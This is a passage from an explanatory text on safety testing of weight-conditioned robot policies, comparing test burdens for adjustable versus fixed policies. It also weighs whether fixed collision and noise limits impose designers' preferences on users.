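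### Testing one adjustable policy or many fixed ones

A weight-conditioned policy is a single piece of software, but it can behave differently under every weight vector. A manufacturer needs about 3,000 test runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that a fixed policy collides on fewer than one errand in 1,000. Testing three group policies to the same standard would take about 9,000 runs, and testing an adjustable policy at each of the 66 settings counted earlier for three objectives would take about 198,000.

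Testing with random weights takes less effort, but it measures only the average. Suppose 1% of weightings make the robot collide on one errand in ten, and the rest never cause a collision. The average is one collision per 1,000 errands, which may look acceptable, but a user whose preferences fall in that 1% would have a collision every few days.

De Heuvel and colleagues' tests show how easily gaps arise. They ran each weighting only 100 times, so the results for any one weighting are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%. Every weighting also had at least one of the three adjustable weights at zero, so these runs didn't test equal weights or any other mixture of all three objectives.

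A single policy also has advantages. Similar weights usually produce similar behaviour, so a test at one setting gives some information about nearby settings, and testers can search for the weights that cause the worst behaviour. Engineers can also fix a fault once instead of in every user's policy, but must then repeat the tests across the whole range of weights. With separate policies, a fault in one user's robot may not affect anyone else's, but each new or retrained policy needs its own tests.

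A safety filter could reduce the work in both cases. If it prevents collisions whatever action the policy proposes, the manufacturer can establish this once for all weights. The manufacturer would still have to check that the robot remains useful, because if the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions, the robot might just stand in front of an obstacle. It would also still have to test across the weights for hazards without a reliable filter, such as a humanoid falling over.

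### Do fixed limits impose someone else's preferences?

Someone has to choose each limit, and that choice isn't purely technical. In the example, tightening the limit from 5 collisions per 1,000 errands to 2 rules out plan B, and no measurement shows which number is right. ISO's requirement to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level also doesn't specify who has to accept it. Engineers may choose limits that suit people like themselves. A speed cap that barely affects someone who can fetch things for themselves, for example, may take away much of a disabled user's independence.

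The reply is that leaving the choice to the user also imposes preferences. If a parent may set the weight on quiet to zero, the child has to live with the parent's preference. A public limit at least applies to everyone, and people can see it and dispute it. It can also leave users free to make every other trade-off, as the limit of 5 does.

This reply is strongest when the limit protects other people. When only the user is at risk, a limit is paternalistic, and an adult who understands the danger has a good claim to override it. An owner might reasonably accept more bumps to their own shins for a faster robot, provided the robot can reliably tell when they are alone. The owner's claim is weaker if the robot inferred the preference from a few comparisons, because they may not know they have accepted any risk.

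Even a well-meant limit can cause harm. If a parent needs an inhaler at midnight, a robot that obeys its noise limit may arrive too late. Manufacturers could allow an exception for emergencies, but it would have to be quick to use in a crisis and inconvenient enough that an impatient parent doesn't use it every night.
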